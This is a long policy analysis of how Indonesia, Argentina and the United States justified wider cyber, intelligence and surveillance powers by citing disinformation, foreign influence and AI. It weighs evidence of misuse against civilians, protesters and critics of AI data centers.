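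It is unclear whether the government or parliament was behind the cyber task in the revision of Indonesia's TNI Law. Law Minister Supratman Andi Agtas said that lawmakers from the previous parliament had initiated the revision and that it did not matter whether Prabowo had asked for it, according to The Jakarta Post's *President Prabowo did not ask for TNI Law amendment* (2025). But VOI's *Revision Of TNI Law* attributes the proposal for a cyber task to the government. The same report shows that parliament could refuse government proposals, since its working committee rejected one to give the military a role against narcotics.

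Supratman later defended the law before the Constitutional Court by citing "hybrid" threats that included terrorism and cyberwarfare, according to MKRI's *Govt, House* (2025), the court's account of the hearing. The ransomware attack supports the case for a stronger coordinator and compulsory backups, but it is weaker evidence for involving soldiers, because the main failure was that civilian agencies did not follow civilian rules.

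### The military patrols the internet

Mass protests broke out in Indonesia in August 2025, first over lawmakers' housing allowances and then over the death of a delivery driver run over by a police vehicle. A deepfake that appeared to show Finance Minister Sri Mulyani Indrawati calling teachers a burden on the state may have added to the anger, and looters later broke into her house. Nobody has shown that the video caused the attack, and Indonesians had many other grievances, but it is the clearest example in this case history of an AI fake that could have put someone in danger.

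In September, officers from the military's cyber unit consulted Jakarta police about alleged crimes they had found while patrolling the internet. Their target was Ferry Irwandi, an online commentator who had supported the protests. The police told them that an institution could not file a defamation complaint.

Ikhsan Yosarie of the Setara Institute, a human-rights group, argued that the military's legal role was limited to cyber defense and that the situation fell far short of the official definition of a cyber crisis (translated in Indoleft's *TNI's cyber patrols exceeding mandate, talking over law enforcement*, 2025). In another statement, Yosarie warned that the patrols could become "a tool of digital repression" (Indoleft, *Cyber patrols*, 2025).

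If Yosarie is right about the law, the March revision did not authorize the soldiers' patrols. A police desk stopped them.

### Article 56

A cybersecurity bill drafted that autumn would have made this kind of work lawful. The law and communication ministries and the national cyber agency prepared it jointly, and a 37-page version dated October 1, 2025 reached journalists. Article 56 listed the TNI, along with the police, among the bodies that could investigate cybercrime. *Militarization, crackdown fears overshadow cybersecurity bill* (Lai, 2025) reported that investigators could question people, examine devices, restrict access to data, and request temporary takedowns of social media accounts and freezes on bank accounts. Only some of these steps would need court approval.

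Rights activists objected mainly that soldiers could investigate civilians. The final text could address most of that objection by limiting military investigators to offenses by military personnel, but Lai's account of the draft mentions no such limit. With that limit, the clause might be unnecessary, since Indonesia's military police already investigate soldiers under a 1997 law.

Critics also worried about military investigators who break the law. Military courts try soldiers even for ordinary crimes, so a civilian mistreated by a military investigator could not bring the case to a civilian criminal court. Indoleft's *Involvement of TNI in Cyber Security Bill threatens civil, democratic freedoms* (2025) reports this argument from a coalition of civil society groups.

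Achmad Munjid, a scholar at the university UGM, takes a more moderate position. He accepts that the military has the skills to meet external threats such as cyberwarfare, but thinks soldiers should not act as investigators or watch civilians who criticize the government. A short clause on foreign attacks would achieve that, but the government's stated reasons for the bill are much broader. The academic paper that accompanies the bill, published on the state's regulations database, peraturan.go.id (2025), mentions economic growth, public order and public services.

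### The plan for a law on foreign propaganda

In January 2026 a second proposal became public, for a law against disinformation and foreign propaganda. The law ministry had written a 67-page memorandum to justify it, and the coordinating law minister, Yusril Ihza Mahendra, said the idea came from Prabowo. According to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, the memorandum warned of foreign influence operations "powered by social media, artificial intelligence, and transnational networks". It argued that Indonesia was vulnerable because many people were online and few had much digital literacy.

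The ministry had a reasonable point about a gap in the law. Indonesia already has at least three laws that cover false information or propaganda, but the main one provides no way to identify and counter influence operations run from abroad. The ministry also promised to focus on prevention and platforms, with prosecution as a last resort.

Other parts of the memorandum are hard to reconcile with that promise. It criticizes the press law for not treating the press as the government's "strategic partner". It also supports limits on foreign money in the media and discusses a legal principle that would let Indonesia prosecute its citizens for what they do abroad. Such a law could apply to a newspaper with a foreign grant, or a student who protests outside an embassy in Melbourne, even if they spread nothing false.

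The timing also weakens the government's account. After the protests of August and September 2025, Prabowo suggested that foreign powers who did not want Indonesia to thrive had backed them. He had already begun to mock critics as "foreign lackeys". He offered the public no evidence of a foreign operation that would explain protests with such obvious domestic causes. Foreign states do run influence operations, and Indonesia is large and strategically important, but that is only a reason to look for evidence.

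### Who spread the disinformation

The best evidence about disinformation in Indonesia implicates the state. Amnesty International's *Indonesia* (May 2026), the summary of a longer report, *Building up Imaginary Enemies*, described campaigns in which hundreds of accounts posted identical videos and images within a short time. The posts accused journalists and activists of working for foreign interests. Accounts presenting themselves as military units took part.

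One target was Andrie Yunus of KontraS, a group that works on disappearances and state violence. Yunus had helped lead peaceful protests against the revised armed forces law. For months, dozens of military-branded accounts and hundreds of anonymous ones called him a foreign agent. In March 2026, attackers threw acid at him in Jakarta, severely burning him. State investigators later arrested four military officers. New videos then claimed Yunus had staged the attack to attract foreign money.

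The news organization Tempo had a similar experience. After online accounts accused it of serving foreign donors, someone delivered a severed pig's head to its newsroom and then a package of decapitated rats.

This evidence has weaknesses. Amnesty inferred intent to deceive from how the accounts coordinated, and an account with a regiment's badge may belong to an enthusiast or an impostor. The arrests in the Yunus case are stronger evidence of military involvement, but they concern the attack and not necessarily the posts. Still, if even some soldiers spread false claims about critics, a law that gives soldiers more power over online speech would empower some of the people it should restrain.

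In 2019 Facebook removed a network of pages and accounts that it linked to employees of the Pakistani army's media wing.

### Where the Indonesian bills stand

The disinformation law was still a proposal in May 2026, when Amnesty warned that it could further restrict free expression. Parliament had not included it in the 67 priority bills for 2026 or in the longer list that runs to 2029, although a bill with the president's support can move ahead of listed bills.

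The cybersecurity bill is much further along. The draft went to Prabowo in February 2026. By then the Lokataru Foundation, a rights group, had listed 22 major concerns, according to Tempo's *Why Lokataru Finds Indonesia's Cybersecurity Bill Concerning* (2026). Lokataru had reasons to distrust the state, since police had accused its director of incitement after the 2025 protests and questioned its whole staff. Commission I, the parliamentary committee for defense, began formal discussions with the government at the end of June.

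To prevent misunderstandings, the committee then decided not to circulate the draft, according to CNN Indonesia's *DPR Rahasiakan Draf RUU Ketahanan Siber Selama Pembahasan* (2026). Rights advocates quoted in Indra's *Transparency concerns cloud cybersecurity bill deliberations* (2026) were already warning about vague provisions, and because the draft is secret, the public cannot tell whether Article 56 is still in it. A few days later, a committee member told reporters that parliament would test parts of the bill with the public. The same lawmaker said that Indonesia was "already in a digital war", according to RRI's *House to Test Cybersecurity Law to Gather Public Feedback* (2026).

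On December 7, 2026, Indonesia's cyber security and resilience bill was still in committee. *Antisipasi Ancaman Siber, DPR Kebut Pembahasan RUU Keamanan dan Ketahanan Siber* (Simanjuntak, 2026) reported that lawmaker Jazuli Juwaini wanted to speed it up because cyber threats were growing, and that he hoped for firm penalties and an end to overlapping rules. A week earlier, another lawmaker had called for revising the 2002 defense law to strengthen cyber defense, according to Antara News' *Indonesian lawmaker urges update to national defense law* (2026). In June, Tribunnews' *RPP Tugas TNI Dikritik, Masyarakat Sipil Sebut Berpotensi Hidupkan Dwifungsi Militer* reported that the government was also drafting a regulation behind closed doors on the military's tasks. That regulation may matter more than the bill because it could determine what soldiers are allowed to do as part of "cyber defense".

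### Applying the four-part test

| Measure | Specific threat? | New or wider power? | Held by a security body? | Used on other people, or kept too long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: PECA, 2016 | Yes, terrorism online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan: PECA amendment, 2025 | No | Yes | In part | Probably |
| Indonesia: armed forces law, 2025 | Loosely | Yes | Yes | One attempt known |
| Indonesia: cybersecurity bill | Loosely | If passed | If Article 56 survives | Too early |
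| Indonesia: disinformation law | No | No bill yet | Unknown | Too early |

PECA is the clearest case of capture. It was passed after terrorists murdered schoolchildren, and within three years investigators were using its terrorism clause against a reporter. The best defense of the law is that it was always a general cybercrime law and that most people who complain to its investigators are victims of fraud or harassment. Prosecutions of journalists may well be a small share of the total, but the cyber-terrorism charge against Jillani can't be explained as ordinary policing of fraud.

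The 2025 amendment is harder to classify because the term "fake or false" information is too vague to identify who belongs to the threat. Strictly, the amendment fails the first part of the test, as vague threat claims tend to, but that doesn't count in the government's favor. Showing that the NCCIA misuses the new offense would require the disputed posts and a check of whether they were true, and the agency doesn't publish such records.

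Indonesia's armed forces law may be an early case. Within six months of its passage, soldiers tried to take action against a government critic, but they failed, and the military's cyber unit was older than the law. If the final cybersecurity law confines military investigators to military suspects and the patrols stop, the fears will have been largely wrong.

### How much of this was about AI

These cases had very little to do with AI. Pakistan's army used the term "digital terrorism" for criticism and false claims of every kind, and the 2025 offense covers typed rumors as well as deepfakes. The fake video of Chaudhry cannot have prompted the amendment, because it appeared more than three months later. Public accounts of the prosecutions described here mention what people said and whom it offended, but none mentions AI-made material.

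AI is more prominent in the Indonesian texts. The disinformation memorandum lists it among the forces behind foreign propaganda, but its remedies concern money, media and jurisdiction and would be much the same if AI were left out. The cybersecurity bill goes further, and the draft that lawmakers took up in mid-2026 would require developers to notify a new national cyber authority when they develop or deploy AI systems, according to *Indonesia cyber bill aims to create powerful regulator, expand oversight of AI* (Kuniawan, 2026). Notification could be a sensible safety measure, because a regulator can hardly inspect systems it doesn't know about. Industry groups object that the bill concentrates too much authority and has too few safeguards.

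Nearly all of these threat narratives came from officials. In Pakistan they came from generals and ministers, and in Indonesia from the president, the ministries and members of parliament. These officials did not need warnings from AI researchers to make their claims, and more careful language from researchers probably would not have changed PECA or the armed forces law. The AI clause in the cybersecurity bill is different because it would regulate the technology itself. Researchers could still tell lawmakers which systems are dangerous enough to justify notification and why a civilian authority should receive it.

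## Case history: intelligence powers in Argentina

The main beneficiary of Argentina's new powers is the State Intelligence Secretariat (SIDE), a civilian spy agency that answers to the president, whereas in Pakistan and Indonesia the armed forces gained many of the new powers. President Javier Milei, a libertarian who took office in December 2023, has rebuilt SIDE through emergency decrees, which have the force of law without a prior vote in Congress. To justify the changes, the government mostly cited foreign influence, terrorism and badly coordinated agencies, and hardly mentioned AI. Meanwhile, the police acquired AI tools of their own.

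### How SIDE came back

Bombings at the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires in 1992 and at the AMIA, a Jewish community center, in 1994 killed more than 100 people. Investigators have never fully solved either case. In 2015 Alberto Nisman, the prosecutor in charge of the AMIA investigation, died of a gunshot wound. During the uproar that followed, Congress replaced the intelligence secretariat with a new agency, the AFI, in the hope of more transparency.

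Argentine spies were misusing their access to personal data well before Milei came to power. The AFI caused a scandal by compiling profiles of journalists, activists and others who had applied to attend two international summits in 2017 and 2018, according to Amnesty International's August 2026 study, *Sensing the Surveillance State*.

Milei dissolved the AFI on July 15, 2024, through an emergency decree, *Decreto 614/2024* (Boletín Oficial, 2024). He revived the name SIDE and gave the new agency four branches, including one for cybersecurity.

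Later that month the Ministry of Security set up the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS), which is separate from SIDE and staffed by federal police and other security forces. Its official tasks include monitoring open social media, using facial recognition, and applying machine learning to old crime records to predict new crimes. The ministry presented AI as a tool against ordinary crime, not as a threat.

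### The leaked plan

In May 2025 the newspaper La Nación reported on a leaked copy of SIDE's secret National Intelligence Plan, which sets the agency's priorities. The plan reportedly covered people who "manipulate public opinion", a phrase that could describe a columnist or a pollster just as easily as a foreign troll farm. The president's office denied that SIDE would spy on opponents or journalists.

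The leak also included parts of a secret directive on monitoring "vulnerable social groups", according to *Marco regulatorio de la inteligencia en Argentina* (2026), a report by ICCSI, a civil society group that follows the intelligence services. Without an official copy, outsiders cannot tell how the plan defined either group or what it allowed agents to do to them. A joint congressional committee is supposed to review the plan and report on it every year.

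### Disinformation in the published policy

Milei approved a public National Intelligence Policy on December 4, 2025, through the Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 864/2025* (2025). In the decree, the government complained that no administration had set such a policy for more than two decades, and it told SIDE, the state intelligence agency, to write a strategy to carry out the new one. The decree does not mention disinformation or AI, but the attached policy, República Argentina's *Política de Inteligencia Nacional* (2025), mentions both.

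SIDE's head, Cristian Auguadra, signed the policy on December 3. He was an accountant who had taken over the agency that same week, according to El Cronista's *El nuevo plan del Gobierno que redefine el rol de la SIDE* (2025). The agency that stood to gain power therefore endorsed the description of the threat.

Disinformation is prominent in that description. One of the policy's ten numbered priorities is the risk of external influence. The policy directs SIDE to monitor outside actors who deliberately spread false or misleading information to sway public opinion or manipulate decision-makers. The definition is fairly careful because it requires an outside source, false or misleading content, and intent.

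Under another, much looser passage, SIDE is to monitor "disruptive disinformation" that could erode the state's legitimacy, with no requirement that the source be foreign. An Argentine newspaper's mistaken story about a minister might qualify, as might a correct story that the minister calls false. SIDE is also supposed to detect "strategic judicialization", which the policy does not define. The term could mean a covert campaign to corrupt the courts or the lawsuits that rights groups file against presidential decrees.

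The policy names AI once, in a list of frontier technologies that also includes quantum computing and advanced biotechnology. It treats these technologies as sources of strategic advantage that rivals might acquire first. The chapter on cyberspace also mentions "algorithmic interference" without explaining it, which is the policy's closest reference to AI-made disinformation.

The fear of foreign influence had some basis. In June 2025 the government announced that SIDE had identified a group of Russian residents who were recruiting locals to spread disinformation, though it released little of its evidence. The policy's narrow definition would cover such an operation without the looser one.

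### What Decree 941 changed

Milei signed a second emergency decree on intelligence, Decree 941/2025, on December 31, 2025, and it took effect two days later when the Boletín Oficial (2026) published it. The decree requires counterintelligence to prevent "influence", along with espionage, sabotage and interference, but does not mention AI or disinformation.

| Subject | Policy approved by Decree 864 | Decree 941 |
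|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | One of ten priorities | A task of counterintelligence |
| Disinformation | Several passages, one not limited to foreign sources | Not named |
| AI | Named once, as a frontier technology | Not named |

The best-known clause lets intelligence personnel apprehend people during intelligence activities, at a court's request, or when a crime is in progress. The third situation adds little, because Argentine law already lets private citizens stop someone they catch committing a crime. The first is controversial because, read literally, it would let an agent seize a person during an operation with no judge or crime involved.

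The wording is unclear enough that El Cronista described it differently in two articles. In one, it listed only court requests and crimes in progress. In the other, it wrote of apprehending people without a court order during an intelligence operation when a crime was under way.

Agents who detain someone must notify the police immediately, but the decree sets no deadline for handing the person over. Supporters of the decree present the duty to notify as the main safeguard, though it is weaker than a duty to hand the person over.

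The decree also makes all national intelligence activity covert. Officials could already keep a great deal secret. In June 2025, the Ministry of Security cited the existing intelligence law when it refused to answer Amnesty International's questions about social media monitoring. The new rule goes further because it covers even harmless activities and nobody has to justify secrecy case by case.

The decree also creates a permanent network of public bodies that must supply information to SIDE under procedures SIDE sets. Its members include the customs and immigration services, the firearms registry and the national registry of persons, which holds identity records for the whole population. Provinces can join by agreement. The 2001 intelligence law already let the secretariat request information from national agencies, but the decree replaces separate requests with a standing arrangement.

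The change most relevant to disinformation has received less attention. Argentine law forbids intelligence agencies from influencing domestic politics, media or public opinion. Decree 941 repeats the ban but exempts counterintelligence, which now includes preventing outside "influence". SIDE could therefore argue that it may covertly shape public opinion to stop a foreign power from doing so.

Some of the decree's provisions limit SIDE. The decree moves cybersecurity from SIDE to a new civilian center, leaving SIDE with intelligence work online. It also keeps a ban on gathering intelligence about people solely because of their political opinions, union membership or lawful activities, and applies it to the data network. The word "solely" weakens this protection, since an agent can always cite a foreign contact as the reason for investigating a union leader. A judge could still use the ban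 against SIDE in a clear case.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government's main argument, set out in the decree's preamble, was that agencies duplicated one another's work and failed to share information, leaving gaps that terrorists or foreign spies could exploit. It cited the bombings of the 1990s and the growing links between terrorism and organized crime. SIDE added that the old system had been "used in a discretionary way" for decades and that the reform would make it more professional. Given the AFI's record, many of its critics would agree with that description of the old system.

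These are reasonable grounds for a reform, but they don't explain why it had to bypass Congress. Argentina's constitution allows emergency decrees only when exceptional circumstances make ordinary lawmaking impossible, and it bars them on criminal matters. The government wrote that waiting for Congress to legislate would cause a significant delay. It also wrote that nobody had taken effective steps to improve information-sharing since the 2001 law, which suggests a long-standing problem rather than a sudden one. In a bill published by the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, left-wing deputies replied that the normal pace of legislation is not an emergency.

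The Comisión Provincial por la Memoria (2026), a human-rights body in Buenos Aires Province, objected that the decree legislates on criminal matters. It also accused the government of blurring the line between national defense and domestic security, which Argentina drew after the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. The decree lets SIDE ask the armed forces for technical and logistical support, and the soldiers who provide it take on the rights and duties of intelligence personnel.

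### Congress and the courts

In Argentina, an emergency decree stays in force unless both houses of Congress reject it, so a divided or inactive Congress helps the president. Opposition deputies Paulón, Farías and colleagues proposed a law to declare the decree void (*Ley de declaración de nulidad del decreto de modificación*). Paulón also drafted a Cámara de Diputados resolution to reject the decree and get the intelligence oversight committee working (*Proyecto de resolución*). In *Inteligencia*, a newspaper analysis from January, Quaglia (2026) doubted that Congress could reject the decree and expected the courts to decide.

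Another group of deputies had already asked a federal administrative court to suspend the decree and declare it unconstitutional, arguing in part that apprehending people is a job for the security forces, according to El Cronista's *Presentan un amparo contra el DNU de Milei*. Other opposition parties filed similar cases. Government sources told El Cronista that they were not worried and were preparing a third reform.

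In August 2026, Amnesty International still described the decree as part of the intelligence system's current legal structure. It also called on Congress to set up the oversight committee and make sure it functioned. A working committee matters for the secrecy rule because it has the clearest legal duty of any body to examine what SIDE does.

Argentine judges sometimes stop Milei's decrees. In June 2026 an appeals court annulled a decree, unrelated to intelligence powers, that had let the immigration office grant citizenship. The court called it an excess of executive power (Cappiello, 2026, *La justicia anuló un DNU de Milei que dio facultades a Migraciones*).

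### What the police did with their new tools

The best public evidence of actual use concerns the police. For its August study, Amnesty examined government purchases, filed information requests and interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires. The study mainly covers the two years to December 2025, so it could include very little of what SIDE did under Decree 941. Amnesty warns about the apprehension clause but gives no example of agents using it.

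The AI unit may have done less than its broad mandate suggests. In June 2025 the Ministry of Security told Amnesty that it was still drafting the unit's rules. In February 2026 the ministry said that four of the five federal forces had no active systems or records connected to the unit. But the four did not include the Federal Police, and the ministry may run AI projects under other names.

The ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025. It bought 69 drones with automated tracking, software called Maltego for mapping people's connections online, and a $33,500 license for Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that searches billions of photos collected from the internet. Officials told Amnesty that specialists use facial recognition only after the fact, in court-authorized investigations. Amnesty could not establish how the police use the Clearview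 license.

There is stronger evidence of mission creep, the spread of a power beyond the purpose officials gave for it, in the police's use of drones. In September 2025 the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, said that the new drones were for criminal investigations and not for demonstrations. But television footage from that March shows federal police flying one of them at a protest outside Congress. In February 2026 the police released a video in which officers described filming demonstrations and explained that the cameras' zoom helps with later facial recognition. Police have ordinary reasons to film large crowds, especially when violence is likely, and the footage does not show that they identified or punished peaceful protesters.

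All 21 people Amnesty interviewed believed that the authorities had watched them or at least knew who they were. Some had changed their behavior. Two migrants stopped going to protests because they feared losing their immigration status, and a journalist dropped a possible lawsuit over surveillance for fear of reprisals. Several, though, were more afraid of tear gas, beatings or online abuse than of cameras. Amnesty chose people from a range of backgrounds, but all of them lived in Buenos Aires and many were activists or media workers, so their answers are weak evidence about Argentines in general.

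Courts have restrained the city government more effectively. Buenos Aires had a facial recognition system for finding fugitives, but officials also used it to track people who were not wanted for any crime, and judges suspended it. The city bought its own Clearview license in November 2025. In March 2026 it told Amnesty that the court orders were keeping it from using the software.

### What is proved, reported or feared

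| Part of the test | SIDE under Decree 941 | Police surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | In part: espionage is specific, "influence" is not | In part: crime in general |
| New or wider power | Proved | Proved |
| Held by a security body | Proved | Proved |
| Used on people who are not the threat | Feared | Proved for filming protests and for the city's suspended facial recognition system, feared for federal facial recognition |

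If La Nación's account of the leaked plan is right, SIDE intended to watch people for trying to shape opinion, months before Decree 941 gave it more ways to do so. That intention doesn't show how SIDE has used its new powers, so the decree is not yet a proven case of capture. Proving it either way would require someone outside SIDE to know how many people its agents have apprehended, on which of the three grounds, and whose records it has requested. American courts publish comparable figures for secret searches, but Argentina's covert-activity rule gives SIDE a reason to withhold its own.

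AI was at most a minor justification for these powers. SIDE would have had the same case for Decree 941 if deepfakes did not exist, and more careful warnings about catastrophic AI risk would probably not have changed its text. Researchers who study disinformation have more reason for concern, because the intelligence policy uses their subject to justify monitoring. They could press the government to drop the passage on "disruptive disinformation" and keep the definition that requires an outside source, a falsehood and an intention to deceive.

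## Case history: critics of AI as a security concern in the United States

In Pakistan, Indonesia and Argentina, officials sought powers to deal with false information, foreign influence and cyberattacks. In the United States, some police analysts and politicians treat opposition to AI as the danger. The analysts warn that it could turn into terrorism, and the politicians suspect that China is behind it. They want to protect American AI, especially the data centers that companies are building to train and run it. The opposition includes most of the country. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed building data centers in their own communities.

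### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

On May 26, 2026, WIRED described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers around the country. The agencies had begun to write about "anti-technology extremists" and "anti-tech violent extremism", according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried...*.

The word "violent" should exclude almost everyone who dislikes AI from that label, because US agencies normally define a violent extremist as someone who pursues political goals through unlawful force. But Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reported that the agencies' concern extended to public anger about AI, data centers and lost jobs. Gizmodo also mentions the monitoring of town hall meetings, which are a proper channel for Americans to object to construction projects.

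One of the documents is a forecast by New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. Its analysts wrote that chaos caused by AI over the next five years might lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity", particularly in big cities. Riethmüller quotes the passage in *Internal documents*, an article for the German site heise. The threat assessment is odd because the analysts seem to agree with the critics that AI could be very disruptive. Police in a city of eight million should probably plan for large protests, but they can do that without tracking who has complained about AI.

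The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of harms from AI. Its entry on the story, *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), classifies it as a "hazard" because AI could plausibly lead to unrest or violence but had not yet done so in the events described.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent one such warning to police agencies across the country. The center's analysts wrote in the bulletin that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers in the region, according to Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained the bulletin and published it on June 1, 2026.

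The bulletin apparently dates from December 4, 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest...* (2026) reported that it has no named author and that about three of its 13 pages concern threats to data centers. The newspaper could not independently verify the document. The analysts cited online news articles, a journal article and DHS reports based on open sources.

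Some of what they found was alarming. Users of a Philadelphia-based anti-capitalist blog and other sites had discussed ways to disrupt data centers, and people had written about burning them down or visiting them with explosives. An officer who reads a post about explosives has good reason to find out who wrote it. Much weaker examples included a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

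The analysts had "medium confidence" that data centers in the region might face physical or cyber threats, but they acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any of them. They predicted that extremists would "likely escalate" their targeting of data centers, even though they had no evidence that the targeting had started.

The most troubling part is the center's list of warning signs, which included "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the phrase refers to lawful conduct. The analysts also expected opponents of three planned data centers to protest. If the center predicts protests and also counts them as a sign of extremism, even a peaceful march will seem to confirm its warning. The indicator would also produce mostly false alarms, since almost everyone who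 protests against a data center has no plan to attack one.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, would not discuss the bulletin itself but told the Inquirer that the center's assessments provide "situational awareness" and are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". That is what a fusion center ought to do, but an officer in another state who receives the bulletin sees protest on a list of signs of extremism and cannot ask the unnamed author what it meant. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin an effort to "demonize community opposition".

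The Inquirer reported no arrest or search resulting from the bulletin. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, Governor Ed Rendell apologized in 2010 because the state's homeland security office had hired a private firm that produced alarming reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking. Sledge and Biddle recount that fusion centers spread across the country after the September 11 attacks and later issued warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. The interest in AI critics is another example of this mission creep.

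### Is there a real danger of violence?

Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial technology. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, received ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. Pendley wanted to damage the internet and had no particular objection to AI, but his case shows that someone can choose a data center as a target and try to buy explosives.

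Researchers outside the police are worried too. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic project, published *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* in November 2026. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said AI's promoters are partly responsible for this extremism because their talk of an inevitable and disruptive technology can make people desperate. If they are right, police who watch AI's critics are looking at only part of the problem.

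An agency that ignored threats against data centers or AI executives would be failing at its job, but it could investigate those threats under ordinary criminal law, without a category broad enough to include a town hall meeting.

### What NSPM-7 does

The administration's general policy on domestic terrorism is in National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). President Trump signed it on September 25, 2025, two weeks after a gunman assassinated the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. AI was not the reason for the memorandum, which opens with Kirk's murder and what it describes as a dramatic rise in political violence (White House, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, 2025).

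Trump put the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of federal agents and local police, in charge of a national strategy to "investigate, prosecute, and disrupt" political violence and intimidation. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), says the aim is to dismantle every stage of organized political violence. The attorney general can recommend groups for designation as "domestic terrorist organizations" and must send the White House a list. Domestic terrorism also becomes a national priority for grants to police, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, a guide for charities.

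A presidential memorandum can tell departments how to use the authority they have, but only Congress can create a federal crime. American law has a procedure for designating foreign terrorist organizations but none for domestic ones, so the legal effect of the new label is unclear. The practical effects may still be considerable, because a group under investigation can lose donors and spend its budget on lawyers even if prosecutors never charge it. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) criticizes the memorandum but also sets out what it "does not, and cannot do".

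Trump's memorandum NSPM-7 lists anti-capitalism and anti-Americanism among the common threads in political violence, and both labels could be applied to critics of AI. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* connects this passage to the Philadelphia bulletin, which drew evidence from an anti-capitalist blog. The connection is possible but unproven. Attorney General Pam Bondi issued instructions for carrying out NSPM-7 on December 4, 2025, the same day the bulletin was apparently finished, so the Philadelphia analysts were probably not following them. Fusion centers were also watching protesters long before Trump signed the memorandum.

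The other provision prioritizes enforcing foreign-agent law against nongovernmental organizations and against Americans with close ties to foreign governments, citizens, foundations or "influence networks", according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. Many research institutes have a foreign donor or foreign colleagues.

### The claim that China is behind the opposition

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in March 2026 that China or Russia might be feeding Americans misinformation about data centers, but that he was not sure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S.* (2026). By June 4, he and two subcommittee chairs had written that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese-linked influence and asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for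 a briefing.

The main change was that two advocacy groups had published reports. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, described Chinese state media, nonprofits with foreign funding and anti-data-center groups as parts of one ecosystem. Power The Future, a right-leaning group, traced money from billionaire donors with foreign ties. Both pointed to funding and similar messages, but Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, noted that neither established that a foreign government had coordinated with a particular American campaign. A reporter asked Trump that day whether he was worried that China was funding the movement. "No, I'm not worried about it," Trump said.

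In a June 10 letter to the Justice Department, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for a full investigation into a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). Cotton cited a 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham's ties to Chinese propaganda, so the suspicion has some basis. The letter's largest figure, more than $2 billion in foreign-linked money for American advocacy groups, is less useful because Cotton did not say how much went to campaigns against data centers, and a foreign donation does not by itself show that a foreign government directed the recipient. Cotton also acknowledged that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

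The best evidence of Chinese interference came out the same day from OpenAI, which has a large stake in data centers. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about data centers and rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X beside links to real news stories. A second group of accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

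OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations because it stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no response. "The debate existed already," Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters in a call that Michigan Public covered. OpenAI would benefit if the public believed China controlled its opponents, so its finding that the operation failed is more believable. However, OpenAI could see only what the operators did with its own product, and a better-run campaign might have used a Chinese model.

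Industry groups blamed China and its allies for what they believed was a barrage of automated posts, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Critics of data centers replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. Even if every suspicious account were Chinese, that alone would not explain opposition from seven in ten Americans, in both Republican and Democratic areas.

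On July 21, Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans widened the request. In a letter published by Representative Gooden's office (2026), they asked the Justice Department to examine whether organizations that lobby or campaign on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register as foreign agents. Cotton had been concerned with a particular network, but Gooden's wording could cover a neighborhood association or American chip companies. Some of those companies oppose export controls on sales to China, as the Chinese government does, but this agreement alone does not show that they take orders from Beijing.

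### The president's posts and the foreign-agent notice

*Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes several of President Trump's posts about opposition to AI. On September 14, he wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and added that only China was happy about it. He also told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post, he called people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". On September 19, he wrote that the government would look for "BAD" using the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Trump offers no evidence of a conspiracy in the quoted passages.

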